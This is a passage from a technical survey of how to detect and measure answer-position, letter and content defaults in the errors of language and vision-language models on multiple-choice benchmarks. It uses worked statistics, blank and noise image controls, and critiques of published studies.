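Suppose a model makes 60 errors on a four-option test with balanced keys, choosing A in 24 of them, B in 14, C in 12 and D in 10. If it guessed evenly among the letters, it would choose each one in 15 of the errors on average. Three statistics summarise how uneven the errors are.

| Statistic | Calculation | Value here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
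| Largest error share | Errors at the most common wrong option ÷ all errors | 40% | How the other errors are distributed, and how much is chance |
| Normalised entropy | −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ ln *s*ₙ) / ln *n*, where *s*ⱼ is the error share of option *j* | 0.96 | Which option the model favours |
| Chi-square | Sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the options | 7.73 | How strong the preference is, since the value grows with the number of errors |

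The largest error share is the easiest measure to understand, but chance inflates it. If a model makes 60 errors and has no preference among the four options, the largest share averages about 32%.

Normalised entropy is 1 when the errors are spread evenly across the options and 0 when they all fall on one. It changes little over the range that matters most. A model with 40% of its errors at A and 20% at each other letter scores 0.96, and one with 70% at A and 10% at each other letter scores 0.68. An uneven answer key also slightly lowers the score of a guesser with no preference.

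Chi-square is the only one of the three that uses the expected counts, so it works with uneven keys. But it measures how strong the evidence for a preference is, not how large the preference is. With 10,000 errors, a model that puts 26.5% of them at A and 24.5% at each other letter has a chi-square of 12, well above the 7.73 in the example, even though its preference hardly matters in practice.

A fourth statistic uses the whole table, including the correct answers. The evaluator divides each row by its total, so that every row adds up to 1, and then adds up each column. If the model has no preference, every column sum is 1, even with uneven keys. In the known-or-guessed model, the column sum is

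*k* + *n*(1 − *k*)*d*ⱼ

Correct answers dilute this measure too. In the earlier example, the column sum for A is 1.36 for the model that can answer 40% of the questions without guessing and 1.12 for the one that can answer 80%.

The same problem affects the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters of the correct answers. Zheng and colleagues chose this measure because raw counts of the model's answers change when the correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. The two models in the example have standard deviations of 5.2 and 1.7 points, although their guesses follow the same pattern.

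*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes another measure, which compares how often a model chooses each letter with how often that letter is correct. It equals zero when the two frequencies match for every letter. This can happen even if the model gets every item wrong, so a zero does not rule out a default option.

### How many errors are enough

On a balanced four-option test, guessing evenly among the options produces a chi-square above 7.81 in 5% of samples, so 7.81 is the conventional threshold for significance. The example's chi-square is 7.73, just below the threshold, even though A has more than twice as many errors as D. An evaluator who relied on the threshold would report no significant preference. With ten times as many errors in the same proportions, chi-square would be about 77, which is very strong evidence of a preference.

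The choice of test also matters in a sample this small. If an evaluator had suspected a bias toward A from the start, 24 or more errors at A would be quite strong evidence, because guessing evenly among the letters produces that many less than 1% of the time. If the evaluator had no particular letter in mind, the test should use the chance that any of the four letters gets 24 or more, which is about 3%. The evidence is suggestive either way, but more items would settle the question better than another test.

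If a model picks A for 40% of its guesses and each other letter for 20%, chi-square has an 80% chance of crossing the threshold once the model has made about 90 errors. If it picks A 30% of the time and the other letters equally often, this takes about 800 errors. A model with 90% accuracy would make that many on a test of 8,000 items, so mild defaults in strong models are hard to detect from errors alone. Chauhan's system made eight errors before the correction, far too few for a reliable estimate.

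A deviation from an even split also means little without an estimate of how much deviation chance would produce. Every finite sample produces some deviation, so the consistently non-zero deviations that Tang and colleagues cite don't by themselves show that models place correct answers unevenly. The larger deviations they report are still convincing.

### When every row looks the same

Comparing the rows of the table can show whether a model's choices depend on the image at all. If a model guesses on every item, its choices have the same distribution whatever the correct answer is. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *TopoPerception*, found this pattern in seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

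The test images were abstract and computer-generated, and came in three types that differed only in their overall structure, such as which parts were connected. Every image had the same question and the same five options. Options B, C and D each described one type of image, and A and E were never correct. On the 300 easiest images, each model's answers had nearly the same distribution for all three types.

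When the rows are identical, accuracy is one third of the share of answers that are B, C or D. OpenAI's o3 scored 12%, so it must have chosen A or E about 64% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues report a very strong preference for A. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3%, so it chose B, C or D practically every time, and mostly C. The 21-point difference reflects only which options the two models favoured.

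Zhou and colleagues suggest that a score near 20% points to random guessing among all five options. GPT-4o scored 22%, but the model mostly chose A and B, a preference that can't be seen from the score alone. The expected error shares are uneven here too. Because A and E are never correct, a guesser that chose all five options equally often would put 25% of its errors on each of them and 16.7% on each of B, C and D.

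As with EuroSAT, the fixed options leave open whether a model that keeps choosing C prefers the letter, the position or the description.

### Column sums that favour A and C

In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) calculated column sums for eight models on ContraSense, a test with 4,698 five-option items. Its computer-generated images show scenes that contradict common sense, such as a boat in a bathroom, so that models cannot rely on which objects usually appear together.

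| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 1.52 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Gemini (version not stated) | 1.72 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 1.23 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
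| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.31 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

A and C have the two highest sums for five of the eight models, including all four commercial ones. E has the lowest sum for every model.

The figures for A are less reliable than the rest because the scoring program records the answer as A when it finds no letter in a reply. If 7% of a model's replies contained no letter and it otherwise had no preference, its column sum for A would be 1.28, the same as GPT-4.1's. This rule cannot produce the surplus at C or the large deficit at E, because it lowers every column except A by the same small proportion.

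Tong and colleagues count such replies as errors, and *DistortBench* leaves them out of the accuracy calculation. The safest way to measure a default is to report these replies in a separate column.

Lin and colleagues suggest that models avoid E because most multiple-choice questions in their training data have only four options. That would not explain why all eight models also underuse D, which four-option questions do include. The content of the options may also contribute. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions, and if the options stayed in their original order, weaker distractors near the end of the list would produce the same pattern.

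Column sums also cannot show how strongly a model prefers an option when it guesses. A sum of 1.3 on a five-option test can come from a model that guesses on every item and picks A 26% of the time, or from one that guesses on 30% of the items and picks A in 40% of those guesses.

### Errors that favour a meaning

A model can have a default answer even when the test gives no list of options. Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, tested four commercial chat models in July 2026 on an eye chart for people who cannot read Roman letters. The chart shows a capital E in many sizes, turned to face right, left, up or down, and the reader names each direction.

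The researchers used four charts on which every E faced the same way, one for each direction, and two charts with mixed directions. A seventh chart with ordinary letters served as a control. They ran each model in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode. Of 50,420 judgements, 10,416 were wrong.

| Model and mode | Errors | Most common wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fast | 4,700 | Right, 59% |
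| Gemini, reasoning | 804 | Right, 67% |
| Grok, fast | 2,956 | Right, 73% |
| Claude, fast | 811 | Down, 80% |
| Claude, reasoning | 736 | Down, 53% |
| GPT, fast | 242 | Right, 53% |
| GPT, reasoning | 549 | Up, 80% |

If a model guessed evenly, each direction would account for about 25% of its errors. Wasif and colleagues state that one direction accounted for 53% to 80% of the errors for every model and mode, but they give no figure for Grok's reasoning mode and elsewhere describe its directions as nearly uniform. The error counts in the table already add up to 10,798, more than the stated total, perhaps because some counts include letters that a model skipped.

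These results show a preference for an answer's meaning. The models wrote a direction for each E instead of choosing from a lettered list, so their preference for "right" could not have come from its letter or position. Wasif and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Grok defaulted to "right" because an ordinary E faces that way.

Gemini's errors in fast mode fit a general default. It scored well on the right-facing chart but only 11% on the left-facing chart, 1.4% on the downward one and 0% on the upward one. Claude, also in fast mode, scored 0% on the upward chart but 100% on the downward one and 99.5% on the left-facing one. Its surplus of "down" answers came mostly from questions where the correct answer was "up". This pattern looks more like confusion between two mirror images than a fallback for every uncertain case.

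Claude's error pattern also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. Through the API, with a prompt that explained how to decode each E, Claude read the upward chart perfectly. The chat application may have used a different version of Claude or processed the image differently, so an error pattern measured in one may not apply to the other.

These shares are less precise than the large error counts suggest. A chi-square test assumes independent errors, but each chart has 61 Es, and the models almost always gave the same answer for every E on a single-direction chart. Claude's 811 errors in fast mode amount to only about 13 misread charts, and GPT's 242 to about four. Charts would be a better unit for a statistical test than individual Es.

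### Even by position, uneven by content

If Wasif and colleagues had offered the four directions as options A to D in a fixed order, with "right" always at B, Gemini's default to "right" would have looked like a preference for B. If they had shuffled the options, a count of letters would not have shown the default. An evaluator therefore needs one table of wrong answers by position and another by content.

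DistortBench, a test from April 2026, shows how different the two can look. Each of its 13,500 items shows a photograph that the researchers damaged in one of 27 ways, such as blur or noise, at one of five levels of severity. The model has to pick the right type and level, such as moderate Gaussian blur, from four options. One distractor names the right type at the wrong level, another names the wrong type at the right level, and the third gets both wrong. The options appear in random order.

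For most of the 18 models, the errors were spread roughly evenly across answer positions. But all of the models picked too mild a level more often than too severe a one, and the imbalance was greatest in the weaker models.

The mix of correct answers does not explain this, because the five levels are equally common. If the wrong levels among the distractors are also a random mix, overestimates and underestimates should be equally frequent. But wrong answers that favor certain content are weaker evidence of a default than wrong answers that favor certain positions in a shuffled test. An option's letter is unrelated to the picture, whereas a model that calls moderate blur mild may have seen the blur and judged it by a different scale. People also find the levels difficult. On average, three annotators with imaging experience identified the type of damage 84% of the time and the level only 70%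 of the time.

A table by content is easy to build when the same answers recur, as with directions, levels of severity or NOTA. When every item has its own options, the evaluator has to sort the distractors by some shared property. *SCOPE* sorted them by similarity to the correct answer in an experiment with the text model Claude 3 Haiku. Judging by the published rates, the most similar distractor attracted about 42% of the wrong answers, compared with 33% under an even split among three distractors. Its share was 44% when it was next to the correct answer and 33% when it was not. Counting wrong answers only by letter or only by content would not reveal this difference, because it depends on whether the two options are adjacent.

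## What models choose when the image tells them nothing

When a model gets an ordinary question wrong, it may have fallen back on a default or misread the picture. Evaluators can rule out a misreading by removing the picture or replacing it with one that shows nothing. The model's answers then depend only on its default and any clues in the wording of the question and options.

In the additive model, let *v*ᵢ be the part of option *i*'s content score that comes from the image, and *t*ᵢ the part that comes from the text. At position *j*, the option's total is

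*s*ᵢⱼ = *v*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

If the image favours no option, the model picks the one with the highest *t*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ. Without the photograph of the yellow-headed blackbird, a model may choose A, the red-winged blackbird, because it is biased toward the first position or because its training text mentioned that species more often. Rotating the options distinguishes between these two causes.

A hedge option such as "none of the above" (NOTA) needs separate treatment. A model that chooses it when the image is pure noise may be right, because the noise is good evidence that no concrete option has support.

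### Ways of removing the evidence

| What the evaluator does | What the model still has | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the image out without saying so | Question, options and wording that implies an image | The model may answer as if it had seen one |
| Leaves the image out and says so | Question, options and a warning | The warning may change how the model answers |
| Sends a black, grey or noise image | Question, options and a real picture | The picture may support an answer such as "grey" |
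| Hides part of the image | The rest of the scene | The surroundings may give the answer away |
| Removes only the question | Image and options | The options may hint at the question |
| Removes the question and the options | Image and an instruction to give a letter | Accuracy can stay at chance despite a strong preference |
| Empties the text of the options | Image, question and labels | The scoring software may decide ties |

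*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish image test, uses the first and fifth of these. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tried the fourth by blacking out an object's pixels and asking whether the object was in the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered yes 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the intact pictures. The black patch keeps the object's outline, so some of those answers may be reasonable inferences.

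When Piercy and colleagues removed both the question and the options, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored close to chance on all six of their video tests. They use this condition to measure letter preference, but counting how often the model chose each letter would show it better. When correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, even a model that strongly prefers one letter scores at chance.

Removing the text shows preferences more directly. In *Addressing Blind Guessing*, the video model Video-LLaVA overwhelmingly chose the second option when all the options were empty. SeViLA, another video model in the study, picks the first option whenever the probabilities are equal. If SeViLA chooses the first option too often, the cause may therefore be that rule rather than anything the model learned.

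### NOTA on noise images

Tong and colleagues replaced every HumbleBench photograph with the same square of grey noise, which makes NOTA the only defensible answer. The 20 open models they tested chose it on 54.14% of the items on average, with a range from 12.74% for VILA1.5 to 90.52% for Qwen2.5-VL. In a second run, they also told the models to rely strictly on the image and to choose NOTA if it did not clearly support any option.

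The table compares these rates with those for real photographs after the researchers removed the correct option. NOTA is the right answer in all three columns.

| Model | Photograph, correct option removed | Noise | Noise with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.9% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Cambrian | 60.7% | 82.3% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3 | 16.6% | 78.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.4% | 71.0% | 5.7% |
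| Ovis-2 | 32.6% | 40.3% | 94.9% |
| InternVL3 | 25.8% | 37.7% | 89.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 8.9% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| VILA1.5 | 12.8% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| Average of 20 models | 26.6% | 54.1% | 66.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL chose "none of the above" for nine in ten noise images, but for fewer than three in ten photographs where the correct option was missing. A model can evidently reject every option for noise and still choose a wrong description of a photograph, so its choices on noise are a poor predictor of its choices on difficult photographs.

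VILA1.5 chose a concrete option for most of the noise images. Of these choices, 41% matched the original answer key, compared with about 20% expected if they were unrelated to it, so many answers must be inferable from the text alone. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the questions, had been instructed to make none of them answerable without the image.

Some of the NOTA answers may also have causes other than caution. NOTA was always last, so a preference for the last position would produce the same answers. All 22,831 items used the same noise image, and another might have produced different rates. The image was also grey. Tong and colleagues cite a case in which Qwen2.5-VL, asked about the sky, answered "Grey". They attribute this to an association between skies and grey, but the model may equally have been describing the image.

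The added instruction raised the NOTA rate for 15 of the 20 models. DeepSeek-VL2's rate fell from 71% to 6%, contrary to the instruction. Its accuracy had also fallen sharply when the researchers shuffled the options, so its answers seem to depend heavily on the exact form of the prompt.

### Offering "Unknown" as the image degrades

Lan and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to yes/no questions and gave them to seven open models. They left the image out, blacked out 75% of its area, or mixed one part image with three parts noise. The last column shows accuracy on POPE, a test of whether an object is in the picture, when the images were noisy and "Unknown" was not an option.

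| Model | "Unknown", no image | "Unknown", 75% black | "Unknown", 75% noise | Yes/no accuracy, 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 5% | 81% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 9% | 78% | 54% |
| Molmo-7B | 0% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 11% | 0% | 1% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that the models have little ability to express uncertainty when evidence is missing. The noise results support this only weakly. The two models that chose "Unknown" most had also lost the most accuracy, while the others could still answer about two-thirds to three-quarters of the questions. With 75% of the area black, all seven still scored between 76% and 81%, so a definite answer was often justified.

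The no-image column is much stronger evidence. Accuracy without an image was 50% to 57%, close to guessing, yet six of the seven models never chose "Unknown". Qwen3-VL-32B hedged on 81% of questions with noisy images but never when the image was missing. Testing only one of these conditions would have made the model seem either very cautious or not cautious at all.

### Choosing at random between equal options

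Another approach is to keep the image and ask a question with no right answer. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with RandomBench, a set of 100 text items and 100 image items published in June 2026. The options are meant to be equivalent, and the prompts generally tell the model to choose at random. The researchers asked each of seven models every question 50 times, without letting them write out any reasoning. They set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 1, so the models sampled from their unadjusted probabilities.

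For each item they calculated the normalised entropy of the 50 choices, where 1 means an even spread. With four options, a model choosing at random would average about 0.98. A model that picked one option 49 times and another once would score 0.07.

| Model | Image items, English | Image items, Chinese | Text items, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.068 | 0.465 | 0.111 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.270 | 0.316 | 0.597 |
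| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.283 | 0.286 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.462 | 0.477 | 0.754 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.583 | 0.628 | 0.614 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.784 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.682 | 0.447 | 0.778 |

None of the models came close to choosing at random. Entropy measures how consistently a model repeats its answer to the same prompt, and on ordinary questions that consistency is usually desirable. A model can therefore have low entropy without defaulting to one position or letter. For example, a model that always picked A on half the items and always picked D on the other half would have an entropy of 0 but no overall favourite.

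Many items also contain a reason to prefer one option. Every model overwhelmingly chose an option marked "Recommended". One item shows a drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" across it and asks the model to name the animal, which is not really a request for a random choice. In another, one of four otherwise identical roses is very slightly blurred, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 44 times out of 50 in English. The blurred rose was third in the row, so a preference for the third position could have produced the same result.

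The most useful item for studying defaults has four empty options. Most models favoured C, which shows a preference for that letter or for the third position. In another item with Greek letters as labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose gamma 86% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 72%. The researchers suggest this is because gamma is common in scientific writing, but it is also the third letter of the Greek alphabet, so position could again be the cause if the labels were in their usual order. When the options were "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", the hedge "Maybe" was the most common choice across models.

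RandomBench therefore shows that models can have strong preferences when nothing else decides the answer, but not how often those preferences decide the answer to a real question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest entropy on both kinds of English item, but in the reordering tests by Paruchuri and colleagues it changed its answer on only 20% of text questions across six orders. On most of those questions, the content evidently outweighed any position preference. A model may also show different preferences when told to choose at random than when it tries and fails to answer a question.

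### Right answers without an image

On many tests, models' blank-image answers match the key much more often than chance, which position and letter preferences alone would not produce when the key is balanced. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the questions from six image and video tests with the pictures removed and the prompts unchanged. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

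Lucky guesses inflate the share of accuracy a model keeps without images. On the five-option questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. If we count only the accuracy above the 20% expected from random guessing, it kept 52%.

Piercy and colleagues also correct for chance in their video tests. Without the video, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept about 51% of its accuracy but only 29% of its lead over chance.

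| Test | Chance | Best simple rule | No video | Black video | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 42.5% | 86.7% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 80.6% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 37.6% | 84.1% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 37.2% | 82.6% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.5% | 68.2% |

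The "simple rules" use no AI model. They pick the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question, the one most like the other options, or the one least like them. The column gives the score of whichever rule did best on each test, so it slightly overstates how well the rules work. Even so, the scores show that the wording alone carries some information about the correct answer.

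A chart question in *See or Recall* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) shows how the options can reveal an answer. The researchers removed a line chart of oil prices and every mention of oil, leaving only "What was the value range?" and four numbered ranges. The first range was in round numbers, 35 to 65. The other three were, in order, about 48 to 61, 37 to 48, and 37 to 61.

GPT-4o chose the correct answer, the fourth option, in 90% of 30 runs. Its stated reason was that this range combines the second and third. Someone who looked only at the option numbers might have concluded that it favors the last position. With the chart and the full question, GPT-4o was right only 67% of the time.

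The question can contain clues too. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) gives the example of asking what is unusual about the colour of a rose, which steers a model towards black or white. Wrong answers can also concentrate on one option because the model remembers a fact about the subject. Li, Miao and colleagues made a chart with invented smartphone market shares and asked which company had the smallest. Without the chart, GPT-4o was never right, apparently because it recalled that Lenovo's real share was the smallest. With the chart, it was right 30% of the time, rising to 100% when letters replaced the company names.

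*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers a reason why models learn to rely on such clues. If the text alone predicts the training answers almost as well as the text and image together, a model that ignores the image makes almost as few training errors as one that uses it. Across the study's ten subject areas, the image added between 1 and 77 percentage points of accuracy.

### Invented images and warnings to guess

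A model that receives no image may show no uncertainty in its answer. Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 open questions about images they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify a bird, Gemini 3 Pro described the plumage of a red-shouldered hawk.

Telling a model that the image is missing can change its answers. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, accuracy fell on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did better without the warning in 23 subjects and better with it in five. The researchers suggest that a model that assumes an image exists uses hidden patterns in the test that it does not use when openly guessing. They tested only one model and one wording, and they do not identify the mechanism. An evaluator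 who includes such a warning may underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

Patterns in a test's text can be strong enough for a model to score well without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray test, without the images. On unseen questions from the same test, it outscored every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned the patterns in this particular test, so the result does not show that other models use the same ones.

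### Telling clues from defaults

A model can score above chance without seeing the image even when the text contains no clues about individual items. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), models without images often gave the same answer throughout, which kept their scores up when it was a common correct answer. But a model that favours one option without seeing the image may also be following a clue in the text. Correcting a model's real answers by subtracting the preferences it showed on a grey image may therefore remove some knowledge along with the bias.

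The same ambiguity affects attempts to clean a test. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of the questions in three tests. Luck accounts for some of these deletions. Even with no clues in the text, at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of the questions.

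Default answers also affect which items remain after cleaning. If one of the models answers "B" whenever it has no image, the procedure deletes every item whose correct answer is B. Any model that still chooses B when it cannot read a picture is then always marked wrong on those questions. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images on MicroVQA, a microscopy test with options from A to E. That is below the 20% expected from guessing. This would happen if the model kept making the same text-based or letter-based choices after cleaning had removed the items where they were correct.

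## Whether evenly spread errors show real ability

If a model's wrong answers fall equally often on every position, the model has no obvious default, and a position preference is unlikely to have raised its score. But the even spread doesn't show how many of its correct answers were lucky guesses, or whether the model can do the task at all.

### The case for the inference

The argument assumes that a model favours one position when it cannot tell which option is correct. *CMMU* (2024), a Chinese-language test of multimodal models, states this: "When a model chooses answers through guessing, there will be positional bias". If that were always true, a model that favoured no position could not have been guessing, and its correct answers would have to come from the picture and the question.

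Models that are guessing often favor certain letters. In *ADAGE*, a text-only test, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) asked 14 open models which of four proverbs fitted a short story in Arabic, Amharic or Japanese. Aya Expanse 8B scored 53.5% in Arabic and chose each letter between 21% and 27% of the time. In Amharic it scored 25.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and chose B or C on 99% of the items.

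The arithmetic of guessing supports part of the argument too. A model that spreads its guesses evenly cannot gain from an uneven answer key, so in this limited sense its score is fair. On a test with *n* options, an evaluator who assumes even guessing can also work backwards from the score to the share *k* of the items that the model knows:

*k* = (accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

Benchmark reports usually don't go as far as concluding that evenly spread errors show real ability. Atabuzzaman and colleagues come closest. They found that InternVL2.5-8B chose the letters fairly evenly and behaved similarly when the letters were reversed, "suggesting more robust reasoning". The stability under reversal supports that conclusion better than the even spread does. Tong and colleagues also argue from stability. They found that shuffling changed the accuracy of 16 of their 20 open models by less than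 2 points, and infer that option content drives those models' answers.

*DistortBench* concludes only that most of the models it tested have little position bias. Its results don't support a broader claim about ability, because Qwen3.5 27B and the reasoning version of Kimi-VL both spread their errors roughly evenly but scored 61.9% and 44.0% respectively.

### Three models with equally even errors

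The table gives the expected results for three models on a hypothetical test of 400 four-option items, shuffled so that the correct answer appears in each position 100 times.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every item | 100 (25%) | 75 |
| Knows 320 items and guesses on the other 80 | 340 (85%) | 15 |
| Always picks the distractor most like the key | 0 (0%) | 100 |

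All three models have perfectly even errors. The formula for *k* correctly gives 0% for the model that guesses on everything and 80% for the one that knows 320 items, but it gives −33% for the model that always picks the look-alike. The share of known items can't be negative, so the assumption of even guessing must be wrong for this model. Its errors are even only because shuffling moved the look-alike around.

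Even the strong model gets 20 items right by guessing, about 6% of its correct answers. Evenly spread errors rule out the possibility that a position preference raised its score, but some of its correct answers can still be due to chance.

Some real models almost always pick a tempting wrong answer. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave text models a description of what a person believed, wanted and felt, and asked which of four continuations of a conversation fitted it. GPT-4.1 scored between 6% and 13% across the three kinds of conversation, and Mistral 24B between 5% and 8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models must have favoured specific wrong answers.

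When the researchers replaced the distractors with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-4.1's scores rose to between 64% and 91%. GPT-4o had written the original distractors, while the correct continuations seem to come from the real conversations, so the models may have preferred machine-written text. The questions were answerable, since a professional counsellor got all 20 items in a sample right and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 80% and 87% on the full sets.

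### Even choices at chance accuracy

*TopoPerception* (November 2025) is the clearest multimodal counterexample to the idea that evenly spread choices show ability. Of the seven models that Zhou and colleagues tested on abstract images, OpenAI's o4-mini spread its choices most evenly over the five options. It was right on 59 of 300 images, or 19.67%. A model that ignored the images and chose each option equally often would be right on 60. Zhou and colleagues read the even choices as a sign of random guessing.

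Ranking the models by how evenly they spread their errors would put o4-mini first, but it came sixth of seven in accuracy, and none of the seven appeared able to do the task. Models that strongly favoured particular options scored both below and above o4-mini, from 12% for o3 to 33.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that models with stronger reasoning scored lower than others from the same company, and suggested that reasoning may interfere with perception. But because the models' choices hardly depended on the image, the differences in accuracy are weak evidence about perception.

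The Amharic results in *ADAGE* show a similar mismatch. Each answer letter was correct on 24% to 26% of the 716 items, so an accurate model would choose each one about equally often.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 20% | 30% | 26% | 24% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 18% | 32% | 24% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10% | 32% | 37% | 20% | 41.3% |
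| Aya Expanse 32B | 6% | 48% | 33% | 13% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0% | 6% | 10% | 84% | 24.0% |

Of the 14 models, the two Qwen models spread their choices most evenly, but Gemma 3 27B, which rarely chose A, had the highest accuracy. Aya Expanse 32B chose B almost half the time and still slightly outscored the most even model.

In Arabic, the better models tended to choose the letters more evenly, which seems to support the inference. But part of this pattern is automatic, because the more questions a model answers correctly, the less any letter preference shows in its counts. Gemma 3 27B's letter counts were close to even in Arabic, where it scored 70.1%, and far from even in Amharic.

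### Errors spread over different kinds of distractor

Errors can also be spread evenly across distractors, so that a tempting one attracts no more of them than an implausible one. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) tested for this. Its benchmark has 800 image questions in eight tasks based on psychological tests. In mental rotation, a model sees an object made of cubes and has to find the same object, rotated, among four candidates. In paper folding, it has to work out where the holes will be when someone unfolds a punched sheet.

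In these two tasks, one distractor closely resembles the correct answer. A model that guessed evenly among the wrong options would choose this look-alike in a third of its errors. Sinha and colleagues ran three tests on the models' errors: a chi-square test on the pooled errors, a separate test for each item, and a regression that allowed for several models answering the same item. They also ran the chi-square test on human participants' errors. The look-alike shares below are converted from the regression results.

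| Result | Mental rotation | Paper folding |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test, models | *p* = 0.44 | *p* = 0.52 |
| Significant items after correction | 0 of 25 | 0 of 50 |
| Look-alike's share of errors, models | 37% | 35% |
| 95% interval for that share | 26% to 50% | 28% to 43% |
| Pooled test, people | *p* = 0.073 | *p* = 0.014 |

Sinha and colleagues' tests are too weak to establish their conclusions that errors were roughly uniform and that look-alikes do not explain the models' failures. The regression would have had an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the look-alike's share had been about 51% in mental rotation or 45% in paper folding. It would usually have missed a share of 40%.

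The tests on single items were even weaker. The table of look-alike choices covers seven models. If the tests used those seven, an item could remain significant after correction for multiple testing only if all seven models got it wrong by choosing the look-alike.

Even if the errors were uniform, that would not show ability. Most models scored close to the 25% chance level on both tasks, while people scored about 80%. Human accuracy fell from above 80% on easy items to about 25% on hard ones, but the models stayed between 20% and 45% at every level of difficulty. Guessing is no less accurate on hard items than on easy ones, so this flat pattern fits guessing well.

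In the paper-folding task, human errors did cluster. The 30 participants answered five questions each and made about 30 errors in total. The published statistic implies that about 55% of these errors were choices of look-alike options, though the sample is small and the statistical test treats each person's answers as independent.

The models' evenly spread errors may have causes other than guessing. Sinha and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mental rotation and found that in 61% of cases it described the correct transformation but then got the angle or the final option wrong. If the model often understands the rotation but fails to match it to the right candidate, its errors could spread over all the wrong options. Evenly spread errors might therefore come from a model with some ability, as well as from one without it.

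### Errors that follow the content

A model that understands part of a question can rule out the implausible options, so when it answers wrongly, it should choose a plausible one. *ADAGE* tests this with three kinds of distractor: a proverb on the same theme as the correct one, a similar proverb from another theme, and a random proverb from another theme.

On the Arabic questions, similar proverbs from other themes made up a larger share of Gemma 3 27B's errors than random proverbs did, by 16.2 percentage points. The much smaller Gemma 3 270M, which scored 24.5%, chose all three kinds of wrong answer about equally often. However, it chose D, the last option, on 89.6% of the items, and its errors were spread evenly across the three kinds only because the options were shuffled.

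Haj Ahmed and Grissom also measured whether different models made the same mistakes. For each item, they calculated the share of wrong answers that fell on the most popular distractor. This share averaged 65% in Arabic and 53% in Amharic, and they compare both with an even split of 33%. That baseline is too low, because chance alone usually makes one distractor more popular than the others. The average item had about six errors in Arabic and ten in Amharic. If those errors were random, the most popular distractor would attract about 54% of them in Arabic and 49% in Amharic. The models' errors therefore overlap somewhat more than chance would produce in Arabic, but only slightly more in Amharic.

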